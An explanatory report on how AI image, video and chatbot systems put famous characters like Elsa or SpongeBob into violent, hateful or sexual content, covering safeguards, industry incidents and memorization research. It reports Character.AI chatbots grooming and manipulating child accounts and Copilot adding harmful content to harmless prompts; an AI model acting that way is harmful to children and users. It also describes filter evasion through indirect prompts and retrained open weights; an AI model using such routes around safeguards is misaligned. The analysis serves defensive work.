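# Keeping Recognizable Characters Out of Harmful AI-Generated Content

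## What does it take to keep a character out of a harmful picture?

Generative AI models turn a written request into a picture, a video or a conversation. Many can reproduce well-known fictional characters such as Mario, Elsa or Spider-Man, and can put them in settings their owners never approved. A character here means a fictional figure that people recognize across poses, styles and scenes. A harmful context is a sexual, violent, hateful or child-endangering setting in which a model shows the character or makes it speak. Public products have already generated characters in such contexts. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, and it advertises the ability to animate mascots and characters.

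The request "Elsa from Frozen stands over a man she has just stabbed" combines a recognizable character with a violent act. A service may well allow either one alone, and the problem comes from combining them. Elsa blowing out candles could go on a birthday card, copyright aside, and a stabbing with no famous character in it could illustrate a crime novel. Banning all images of Elsa or all stabbings would block these acceptable uses too, so a developer who wants to block only the combination needs a rule that specifically covers it.

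In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) formalized this problem. Their example is "kids", "drink" and "wine", three harmless concepts that together show underage drinking. They write a combination as m = c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ, where each c is a visual concept and ∧ means "and". They aim to change the model so that it rarely produces the unwanted theme but draws everything else about as well as before. A theme can be worded in many ways ("child drinking wine" and "underage teen with a cocktail" share no words), so they collected 100 prompts for each of ten themes, adjusted the model on one prompt per theme and tested it on the other 99. None of the ten themes involves a fictional character, so the work supports the general point about combinations but doesn't settle much about characters like Elsa.

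The character can be broken into parts in the same way. Nie and colleagues point out that a model may still draw a convincing Superman after unlearning "Superman", because it can combine a man, blue tights and a red cape.

### How a diffusion model makes the picture

Safeguards act on particular parts of an image generator. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model.

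In training, an encoder first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, written z. The training program adds random noise ε to the latent, sometimes a little and sometimes a lot. A neural network then has to predict the noise, given the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the picture's caption y. The program adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to shrink the average of this squared error:

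‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction and τ(y) is the text embedding, the list of numbers a text encoder produces from the caption. Stable Diffusion typically uses a ready-made text encoder named CLIP (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing some of the predicted noise each time. Rombach and colleagues mention runs of 25 to 1,000 steps. A decoder then expands the cleaned latent into pixels.

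The prompt influences the picture through cross-attention. Each location in the latent supplies a query Q, each word of the prompt supplies a key K and a value V, and the layer computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer scores each word's relevance to each location, the softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and the location receives a blend of the words' values in those proportions. A word's shares across all locations form a map for that word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for a picture of a bear and a bird.

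The text encoder processes the words of a prompt together, so the numbers for "Frozen" and "stabbed" carry some trace of Elsa. Removing only the numbers for "Elsa" leaves that trace in place.

The rough structure of an image forms in the early, noisy steps, and the fine detail comes later. To find out when a combination of concepts takes shape, Nie and colleagues retrained the model's behavior in different parts of this process. They scored the images with CLIP, which rates how well a picture matches a text. The original model scored 33.1 for the target combinations and 31.4 for the single concepts in them. Retraining the noisiest quarter of the process lowered the combination score to 22.4, while the single concepts still scored 29.8. Retraining the last quarter lowered the combination score only to 31.0. How the concepts combine therefore seems to be largely settled in the early steps,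 before much of the picture is visible.

A model that only follows these steps tends to follow the prompt loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. (An earlier method needed a separate image classifier trained on noisy pictures, hence the name.) During training the program blanks out the caption at random for some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without. During generation it makes both predictions at every step and combines them:

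ε̃(z, c) = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

In this formula, z is the noisy latent, c is the text embedding, ε(z, c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε(z) is the prediction with a blank prompt, and w is the guidance strength. The right-hand side equals ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)], so the program takes the prediction with the prompt and moves it further away from the prediction with a blank prompt. If one number in the prediction is 0.6 with the prompt and 0.4 with a blank prompt, then w = 3 gives 0.6 + 3 · 0.2 = 1.2.

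Ho and Salimans found that a larger guidance weight w improves individual images but reduces variety. In a toy example with three classes of points, stronger guidance moved each class away from the others and concentrated it in a smaller region. If that carries over to prompts, strong guidance should make Elsa look more like Elsa and less like a generic blonde princess. Most users want this, but it would also make her easier to recognize in a harmful picture.

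Developers can replace the blank prompt's embedding with that of some unwanted text, called a negative prompt, and the formula then pushes the image away from that text. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tried this as a defense on 50 popular characters.

Newer image models have changed some components. FLUX.2, from Black Forest Labs, is a rectified flow transformer. It is closely related to a diffusion model but learns a straighter path from noise to image. One version still lets developers set the number of steps and the guidance scale (Black Forest Labs, 2025).

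In video, a scene can turn violent over a series of frames that each look innocent, and the character can speak. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the safety report for a video model, lists checks on output frames, audio transcripts and scene descriptions as well as on the prompt. A chatbot can also play a character in text alone. A language model writes the lines, usually under a system prompt (hidden instructions from the developer) that describes the persona, and people recognize the character by name, manner and backstory. There is no image guidance to adjust, and the harm may build up over a long conversation.

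### Why a character is harder to block than an image

Blocking one known image is a fairly well-defined task because a program can compare new files against its pixels. Blocking a character like Elsa is harder because her appearance can change. She can face away, wear a winter coat, or become a plush toy or a charcoal sketch, and a six-year-old will still recognize her. He et al. write that characters behave like general concepts, with many poses, sizes and variations, so methods built to stop near-exact copies of training images fit them badly. Users don't even have to name the character. In the paper's tests, the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

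Copyright scholar Matthew Sag calls the tendency of models to reproduce popular characters the "Snoopy problem". James Grimmelmann and Timothy Lee prefer the "Italian plumber problem", according to TechnoLlama's *Snoopy Mario Pikachu and reproduction in generative AI*.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain why deleting a character's pictures from the training data and retraining the model may not remove the character. A developer can delete a particular Spider-Man image, but the model learns "Spider-Man" as a pattern across many images, and nobody knows exactly which ones contribute to it. If photographs of people in Spider-Man Halloween costumes stay in the dataset, the model may still learn the character from them. If the developer also removes comic books, spiders and everything in red and blue, the model loses a great deal that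 nobody objected to.

CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses, can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse. Its training data had no unlicensed copies of Mickey Mouse artwork, but it did include people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. One model and one character make a small sample, but one case is enough to refute the idea that keeping unlicensed copies of a character out of the training data guarantees that a model can't produce that character.

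### Four places for a safeguard

A developer can step in at the prompt, during generation, in the weights or at the output.

Before generation, a program reads the prompt and can refuse or rewrite it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks each request against policy before the image model receives it. During generation, the developer can steer the noise predictions, for instance with a negative prompt.

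A developer can retrain or edit a model's weights so that it no longer produces a concept, often by training it to produce a replacement. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) did this for ten concepts at once in the image model Z-Image, turning cats into dogs and bananas into apples, with little loss on ordinary prompts. All ten were everyday objects. A cat is arguably easier to replace than Elsa, since almost any dog is acceptable in its place.

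A separate model, called an output classifier, inspects the finished image and blocks it if it breaks a rule. OpenAI's service also does this. When the company tested the model it calls Sunburst on prompts designed to provoke violent or gory images, 0.64% of them ended in a forbidden image that the safeguards missed. But the tests use categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, which mostly describe what happens in the picture. Fictional characters have no category of their own, so a moderately violent scene that would be acceptable with a stranger in it may also pass with Elsa in it, unless another rule blocks it.

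Bogen and colleagues also point out that a filter has to recognize Spider-Man to block him, so somebody has to train it on Spider-Man. Even a developer who removed every trace of the character from the image model would probably have to keep that knowledge elsewhere in the system.

How well these safeguards work depends on who runs the model. With a hosted service, users send requests to the developer's computers and have no direct access to the model. With a downloadable, or "open-weight", model, the developer publishes the weights and users run them on their own machines. For example, FLUX.2 [dev], which has 32 billion parameters, runs in compressed form on consumer graphics cards.

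| Where the safeguard acts | Hosted service | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer checks every request | Absent unless the user installs a check |
| Generation | The developer controls the steering | The user controls the steering |
| Weights | The change applies to every image | The change comes with the file, but the user can retrain it |
| Output | The developer checks every image | The user can leave the filter out |

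A change to the weights is the only safeguard that comes with a model by default, which is a large part of why researchers have worked on it so much. Nie and colleagues argue that such changes are harder for users to get around than filters are. Users can still get around them, because anyone with the weights can train them further, for example by adding a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that lets a model generate new subjects or styles.

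Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges that users can run open-weight models without oversight and modify them, and that the developer cannot fully recall the copies if someone finds a flaw later. In response, the company combines filtered training data, further training against misuse, filters supplied with the weights, and a license that requires users to run filters. The license binds only people who are willing to obey it or whom the company can find. The further training cut the number of successful attacks by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. Those attacks sought sexual images of people without their consent and child sexual abuse material, so the figures don't directly measure how well the training protects cartoon characters. The evaluation also could not measure what happens when users retrain the model, which is the most important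 test for a model that people can download.

### Whose interests are at stake

People want characters kept out of harmful pictures for different reasons, and the reasons call for different rules.

The first concern is the audience, especially children. A small child looking for Elsa may find a picture of a stabbing because Elsa is in it. This concern is about the combination of character and violence, and it is strongest where children actually see the result. The combination can also harm the owner's reputation. Disney sells Elsa as a friend to children, and US trademark law recognizes some kinds of damage to a famous mark's reputation as "tarnishment".

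Copyright, by contrast, protects the character's expression whatever the setting, so an unlicensed picture of Elsa with a birthday cake can infringe as readily as one of her with a knife. A developer worried mainly about copyright will therefore want to block the character altogether. Where the block works, it would also prevent the stabbing picture, but it would stop many harmless pictures too. Without an exception, it would even stop the owner from using the tool to draw its own character.

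Safeguards also affect users, whose parody and criticism often need the combination that a safeguard blocks. A cartoon about gun violence, for example, may put a rifle in a beloved character's hands to make its point. OpenAI has moved somewhat toward this view. When it launched a new image generator in March 2025, its head of model behavior wrote in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company was shifting from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on preventing real-world harm.

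That kind of precision is hard to build. Bogen and colleagues note that even courts struggle to say where fair use ends, and that the answer depends partly on what someone will do with the image, information a generative system typically lacks. The same picture of Elsa with a knife could be a horror fan's private joke, a newspaper cartoon or the thumbnail of a video aimed at toddlers.

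## What has happened when public AI products put characters in harmful settings?

Between late 2023 and early 2026, Microsoft, Character.AI, OpenAI and ByteDance all drew public complaints about famous characters in their products' output. Some people objected to what the characters were doing, such as SpongeBob giving a speech as Hitler. Others, mostly the studios, objected that the company had no license to use the characters, regardless of what the characters were doing. News coverage tends to mix these complaints, as do some of the studios' letters, but it helps to separate them because fixing one may not fix the other.

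### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Microsoft's Copilot Designer made pictures from written requests, using technology derived from OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, spent months red-teaming it, deliberately trying to make it misbehave to find its faults. In December 2023 he warned the company about sexual and violent output, according to Windows Central. In January 2024 he raised concerns about DALL-E 3 itself and alleged that Microsoft's legal team had blocked his attempts to alert the public, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*. On March 6 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency.

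One picture he obtained showed Darth Vader standing next to mutilated children. GZERO Media lists others showing Elsa amid the wreckage in Gaza, Elsa in an Israel Defense Forces uniform, and Disney-branded handguns, beer cans and vape pens.

These pictures would need different safeguards. A filter trained on gore has a fair chance of catching pictures of mutilated children, whichever character appears with them. Elsa in a uniform involves no blood or nudity. People object to it because she is a children's character and the war is real, so a filter would have to recognize both Elsa and the uniform. The branded handgun needs only a logo, not a character, so a filter would have to recognize logos too.

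Jones also complained that the tool sometimes added harmful content to harmless requests, calling this "one of the most concerning risks" (Fortune, 2024). Checking prompts can't help much in those cases, because the prompts themselves are harmless. According to CNN, he also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for children despite risks it knew about.

CNBC, which broke the story, used Copilot to make images like the ones Jones described. Tom's Hardware, in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, reported that its own tests had also produced many offensive images. The outlet had written in January that image generators were producing offensive pictures containing copyrighted characters. There is good evidence, then, that Copilot could make such pictures, but it is much less clear how often an ordinary user would have encountered one, since the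 testers were trying to produce them.

Microsoft replied that it had recommended that Jones use its "robust internal reporting channels" to investigate and address the problems. Jones had asked the company to withdraw Copilot Designer from public use until it had better safeguards, and by his account it refused. CNBC and Tom's Hardware tested the tool around the time of his letters, so their results don't show how well any later safeguards worked.

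### Character.AI

On Character.AI, users create chatbots with a chosen personality, and other users talk to them. In September 2025 two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, reported on conversations between the company's chatbots and accounts registered to children. The groups found "grooming and sexual exploitation" and "emotional manipulation", among other problems, according to Axios' *Scoop* on the dispute that followed.

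Disney cited the report when it sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that often precedes a lawsuit (MLex, *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI*, September 18, 2025). Disney complained that the service was full of bots impersonating characters from its classic films, Pixar, Star Wars and Marvel, and that some were "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children". It said this was doing extraordinary damage to its reputation. It also alleged copyright infringement and argued that the bots misled people, including vulnerable young people, into thinking Disney had licensed and endorsed them.

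Axios summed this up by saying that Disney's main concern wasn't just financial, because it feared long-term damage to the brand. That seems fair, but money mattered too. Disney also accused Character.AI of monetizing its characters and "freeriding" on the goodwill of its famous marks, and damage to a brand can lose a company money. Still, of the owners' complaints in these four episodes, this is the one most clearly about harmful context. A Disney bot that discussed only harmless topics might still have infringed Disney's rights, but Disney couldn't have accused it of exploiting children.

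Character.AI answered that users generate all the characters on its platform. It said rights holders always get to decide how people interact with their characters, and that it had removed the Disney ones in response to Disney's request. The first point has some force, since the idea of making a Disney bot came from a user. But the language model writes the lines, and the company that runs the service can restrict what it writes and who may talk to it, whoever thought of the persona. (Whether the law sees it that way is a separate matter.)

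The evidence for the removal is mainly the company's own statement. Even if the company removed every bot on Disney's list, users could still make new ones. A user could leave out Elsa's name and describe an ice queen with a younger sister and a talking snowman. Removal on request also requires the owner to find the bots first. It helps Disney more than it helps the children in the report, because a bot that grooms a child is just as dangerous with a made-up name.

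Character.AI told Axios that it wanted to work with rights holders and give them tools for "controlled, engaging and revenue-generating experiences" with their characters. But the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in October 2026, as Dent (2026) reported in *Character.AI just filed for bankruptcy*. Ten days earlier, its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, had joined Disney as chief technology officer. Disney planned to spend about $180 million over three years on 66 more recruits from Character.AI's workforce of about 86, according to Lang (2026) in *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI*. It also offered $20 million for a license to some of the startup's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims.

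### OpenAI's Sora 2

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. At launch, the model could generate a copyright owner's characters unless the owner opted out, as Jackson (2025) explained in *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

Sora 2 users immediately began making clips of well-known characters. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes what a reporter saw while scrolling through the app, including Pikachu stealing from a pharmacy, SpongeBob as Hitler railing against the "scourge of fish", and a title screen for a Nintendo game called "Mario's Schizophrenia". SpongeBob as Hitler is a hateful context by almost any definition, although someone might defend it as satire. Pikachu shoplifting is closer to an ordinary cartoon gag, and the owner's stronger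 complaint is probably that nobody asked permission. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*, described many of the clips as humorous and some as offensive.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded within days, writing that rights holders would get "more granular control over generation of characters", according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Backtracks on Copyright Policy for Sora 2 After Wild Videos Appear* (2025). He said many of them were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to specify how people could use their characters, "including not at all". PetaPixel called this a switch from opt-out to opt-in, while Jackson's headline described it as letting owners opt out.

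The difference matters most for owners who do nothing. If Disney never contacts OpenAI, the model may draw Elsa under an opt-out rule but shouldn't under an opt-in rule. A large studio with a legal department can cope with either, but a small author who has never heard of Sora gets no protection from an opt-out.

Neither rule deals with context. Once Disney has opted Elsa in, a plain opt-in system has no basis for blocking the stabbing while allowing the birthday candles. Altman's phrase about specifying *how* people use a character suggests that an owner could allow Elsa at a party but forbid her in a murder scene. That would require a rule about combinations of character and scene, not just a list of forbidden names.

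Users first noticed the many refusals. About a week after launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora 2 was rejecting many kinds of prompts, including some for public-domain characters, which anyone may use. 404 Media later described the new rule as opt-in and argued that it had not solved the copyright problem.

Both reports can be right, because a filter that relies heavily on names could refuse a public-domain character whose name is on its list and also miss an indirect prompt, which describes a character without naming it, as "videogame, plumber" does for Mario. The reports come from informal tests by journalists and users, so they don't provide error rates for either mistake. They mostly concern whether a character appears at all, and they don't show how often a permitted character appeared in a hateful or violent scene.

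In December 2025, OpenAI and Disney announced a large opt-in license that would let people use characters such as Mickey and Minnie Mouse in Sora and in ChatGPT's image tool. Disney+ would show a curated selection of the Sora videos. The license covered the characters but not the actors who play or voice them, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

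A license has an advantage over a general opt-in because the owner can write conditions about context into the contract. Little is known about how far Disney did so. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, Traube, a lawyer, said he couldn't find a filed copy of the license agreement but assumed it was "very, very light" on limitations.

OpenAI and Disney had expected people to start making videos with the licensed characters in early 2026. On March 24, OpenAI said it would discontinue Sora and that the two companies were winding down their partnership. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) attributes the decision to an effort to simplify OpenAI's products. Sora's downloads had also fallen 45% by January. Neither explanation has much to do with harmful videos such as those showing SpongeBob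 as a Nazi, so the shutdown is not good evidence of whether Sora's safeguards worked. It also left at most a few months to test whether the safeguards would keep licensed characters out of such videos.

Disney dropped the investment but said it would "continue to engage with AI platforms", according to ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora*. In August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok users make short videos with Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters, as CBS News reported in *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*. Some of these fan-made shorts will appear on Disney+, according to Lang (2026) in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*. By late 2026 the Sora license had ended, but Disney was still willing to let the public use its characters on terms it had agreed to.

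### ByteDance's Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video model Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day. According to Axios, Disney accused ByteDance of supplying the service with "a pirated library" of Disney characters, as if they were free clip art. Disney's examples included videos of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Grogu (better known as Baby Yoda) and Peter Griffin from *Family Guy*.

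This complaint differs from the one Disney had made to Character.AI five months earlier. The passages that Axios quotes are about copying, distribution and payment, so Disney could have written much the same letter about a harmless video of Grogu. The clip that caused the most alarm in Hollywood showed two real people, Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, fighting on a rooftop, rather than fictional characters. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA protested about the use of its members' voices and likenesses.

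Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), the major studios' trade group, then sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI firm, as Axios reported in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*. The MPA also complained of infringement, saying that Seedance closely replicated distinctive characters.

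ByteDance told the BBC that it respected intellectual property rights and was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards", according to Screen Daily. The MPA replied that it needed "far more than general statements" and gave the company until February 27 to set out in writing what it had done. Disney had some reason to expect pressure to work, because Google had reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters after Disney sent it a similar letter in December 2025. Disney and other studios were also already suing the image generator Midjourney.

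The details came in late March, when ByteDance began releasing Seedance 2.0 internationally through its video editor CapCut. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes several measures:

- CapCut would block unauthorized copyrighted characters.
- The model would refuse to make videos from images or clips that contain real faces.
- Every video would carry a visible watermark, hidden marks and a record of its origin, so that people could identify it after someone shared it elsewhere.
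- ByteDance would monitor for violations, and an outside red team had helped it prepare.

Paying users in seven countries, not including the United States, got access first. Only the first of these measures directly keeps a character out of a video. A watermark can help an owner trace a harmful clip only after it has been made.

The new safeguards have had some testing, but the evidence is weak. The Next Web reported that testers could still use creative prompting to get "likeness-adjacent" figures, which evoke a character or a real person without quite reproducing them. It attributed the tests to unnamed "industry observers" and gave no success rate. These near misses may matter more for harmful context than for copying. An owner may find it harder to prove that a slightly altered SpongeBob is a copy. But if most viewers take a square yellow figure in a Nazi uniform for SpongeBob, the damage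 to the character's reputation is probably about the same as from an exact copy.

ByteDance launched a successor, Seedance 2.5, on July 31, 2026, as it announced in *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Early signs are more encouraging. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a short summary of a report in the trade paper Deadline, says research found the model "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The summary doesn't name the researchers or explain their method. If the result holds up, the model would also keep SpongeBob out of Nazi uniforms, but it would block harmless parodies too.

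On August 17, ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum on copyright safeguards. It covers Seedance and the image model Seedream, and ByteDance said the newer versions already had stronger protections, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). The two organizations announced a framework for how these models may draw on existing films and shows but did not readily share specifics, Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell how the models should handle a licensed Shrek in a violent scene, or a green ogre that closely resembles him.

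## Do models memorize characters from their training data?

A model that draws Elsa could be reproducing one particular training picture, such as the *Frozen* poster, with the same pose and background. This is called exact memorization. The model could instead be making a new picture in which she is easily recognizable, because it has learned her braid, dress and face from thousands of different pictures. This is called design-level memorization.

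Technical studies have mostly measured exact memorization. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) use "memorization" only for copies of a specific training image and call recognizable likenesses that aren't such copies "imitation". In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama and got a picture that was plainly Obama but not close to any training image, so they didn't count it as memorized.

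The kind of memorization that matters most for keeping characters out of harmful pictures is learning a character's design. The training data presumably contain very few pictures of Elsa stabbing someone, so a model that could only copy would rarely be able to produce one, but a model that has learned her design can put her in any scene it can draw. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) repeats Matthew Sag's explanation of the Snoopy problem, which is that some characters appear so often in training data that a model learns a general concept of them, which users can easily get it to reproduce.

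In theory, diffusion models should copy their training images far more than they do. Training reduces the error in the network's noise predictions, and *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a powerful enough network with the smallest possible error would output exact training images every time. Real networks fall short of that, probably in part because their capacity is limited. According to Nasr and colleagues, Stable Diffusion had 890 million weights and 160 million training images, which is between five and six weights per image and far too few to store each one. But the network can learn a character design that appears in thousands of images once and lower its error on all of them.

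### Two early counts of copied images

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (December 2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues tested how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 copies its training images when nobody is trying to make it copy. They drew 9,000 random captions from a set of 12 million training images, generated a picture from each caption, and searched the 12 million for the closest match. They counted a picture as containing copied content if an object in its foreground or background appeared identically in a training image, apart from minor changes such as flipping or cropping. They found candidates with a copy-detection network, which scores how similar two images are.

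About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among them. The matches they show include a poster for *Captain Marvel* and a particular sofa. The sofa appeared about 20% of the time when a prompt contained the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print". Oddly, none of the pictures matched the training image that supplied its caption. The true rate is probably higher than 1.88%, because the researchers searched only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data.

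Nasr and colleagues went looking for copies where they were likeliest. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in the training set and generated 500 pictures from each one's caption, 175 million in all. If at least 10 of the 500 came out nearly identical despite different starting noise, they flagged the result as a probable copy. Then they compared it with the training image, using this distance:

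ℓ₂(a, b) = √( Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are corresponding pixel values in the two images, and d is the number of values in each. They counted a distance of 0.15 or less as a match. For comparison, re-saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it a distance of about 0.02. They found 94 matches this way, and checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye brought the total to 109.

Even with 500 attempts at each caption, only 94 of 350,000 captions, or 0.027%, produced a copy. That is about one-seventieth of the rate Somepalli and colleagues found, although they used random captions and single attempts. Most of the gap presumably comes from the definition of a copy, since Somepalli and colleagues count a copied sofa in a new room and the other study does not. Any single figure for how much image models copy should therefore be quoted with the definition it uses.

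Neither figure measures how often a model reproduces a character, because a picture of Captain Marvel in a new pose would have failed both tests. Of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted, 58% were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject, 17% were products for sale and 14% were logos or posters.

### Film stills from commercial generators

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (January 2024), cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and film concept artist Reid Southen tested two newer commercial products, Midjourney and DALL-E 3. The pictures they published show recognizable actors and characters from films, television and video games. According to Open Future's *Copyright has a discovery problem* (2024), some closely resembled frames from popular films, and generic prompts were enough to produce them. Marcus wrote that Tom's Hardware had already replicated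 the gist of the results.

Unlike the academic studies, these tests involved characters directly. They also mix the two kinds of memorization. A near-copy of a film frame is exact memorization, which is unsurprising because studios and reviewers repeatedly post the same few stills. A familiar character in a scene that no film contains is design-level memorization. The pair were looking for striking examples, so their results show that commercial models could do both, but not how often ordinary users would see either.

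### Why removing duplicates does little

Both academic studies linked copying to repetition in the training data. In Somepalli and colleagues' sample, a random training image had 11.6 copies in the dataset on average, while the images that Stable Diffusion closely matched had 34.1. The obvious remedy is to remove the extra copies before training, which developers call deduplication.

Removing duplicate images from the training data reduces memorization, but less than one might hope. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny pictures, and retrained the model. The number of training images it reproduced fell from 1,280 to 986, a drop of 23%. They expected a larger effect on web-scale datasets, where they had seen a stronger link between duplication and copying. But Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion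 Models*, found that systems trained on deduplicated data still produced "template verbatims", training images that are largely intact but have some parts changed. For example, a shop that sells one mug with forty different prints could create such a template, because its forty photographs aren't quite duplicates.

Deduplication does little to stop a model from memorizing a character's design. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of Elsa, 300 of which are copies of one poster. Perfect deduplication removes 299 pictures and leaves 9,701, each showing the same braid and dress. A program that treated all of those as duplicates would be detecting Elsa rather than copied images.

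Verma and colleagues' work suggests that 9,701 is far more than a model needs. They collected four sets of 400 names (celebrities, politicians, classical art styles and modern ones) and estimated how many training images showed each. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name with versions of Stable Diffusion and looked for the number of training images at which the likeness suddenly improved. The thresholds ran from 112 images for classical art styles to 527 for celebrities' faces. (They summarize the range as 200 to 600.)

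The experiments didn't include fictional characters. A cartoon character varies less from picture to picture than a real face does, which might make the character easier to learn, but that is a guess. The method also compares different people within one finished model, instead of retraining the model with more or fewer pictures of the same person, and it assumes that the model learns equally from every picture. Still, 15 human raters' judgments agreed with the celebrity threshold 82.5% of the time. Unless characters are very much harder to learn than faces, a popular one will easily exceed the threshold.

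### Newer models

Exact copying has probably become rarer since 2022. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues note in *Finding Dori* (2025) that newer models learn from more carefully curated and deduplicated data, which reduces copying. But they ran most of their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because it was the only model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that reproduce training images. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses 10 apparently memorized images for Midjourney v6 and 74 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but these are collected examples and don't measure how often either model copies.

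Outsiders also have trouble measuring memorization in newer commercial models. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that earlier extraction methods relied on aids such as known captions or access to the training set. Companies rarely provide either, so having few reports of copied images is weak evidence that a model doesn't produce them.

Some evidence suggests that larger models copy more. Nasr and colleagues extracted 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated images from Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion, and called this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. The comparison is a bit unfair because their Stable Diffusion figure covers the top 350,000 images. A better comparison uses images unlike the rest of the training set. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 it was tested on, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Imagen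 had also trained for longer on a smaller dataset, so size may not be the whole explanation.

Design-level memorization shows no sign of going away. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, used Google's Nano Banana 3 Pro to make a series of Super Mario pictures that, as far as they know, appear nowhere in the training data. They argue that standard memorization tests mislead in both directions. The tests flag generic material, such as a stock mannequin from T-shirt listings, and they can miss a character who comes back in a new pose. (Whether either counts as copying in law is a separate matter for the courts.)

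Recent papers have looked beyond whole-image copies. *TACO* (2026) distinguishes global memorization, which reproduces a training image's overall layout, from local memorization, which reproduces only part of the image. If a model copied Elsa's figure from a poster into a new scene, that would be local memorization. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier work found local memorization harder to detect and reduce. The same paper reports that when people adapt a model with an add-on called a LoRA, memorization gets stronger as the LoRA gets larger. This matters for characters because fans often share LoRAs made to draw one character well.

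Video models can memorize movement as well as appearance. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) measures the two separately and reports extracting training data from several models, using 500 prompts prone to memorization. A character's walk can be as recognizable as its costume, so viewers might still recognize a character by its movement after a safeguard has changed its appearance. The study doesn't test characters' movements, and it predates Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0.

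### Does memorized content sit in a few neurons?

If a model stored Elsa in a few neurons, a developer could erase her fairly simply by finding those neurons and setting their weights to zero, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. No prompt could then reproduce her. If her design is instead spread through the weights, changing a few of them may only break the link between her name and her picture, so a prompt that describes her without naming her might still produce her.

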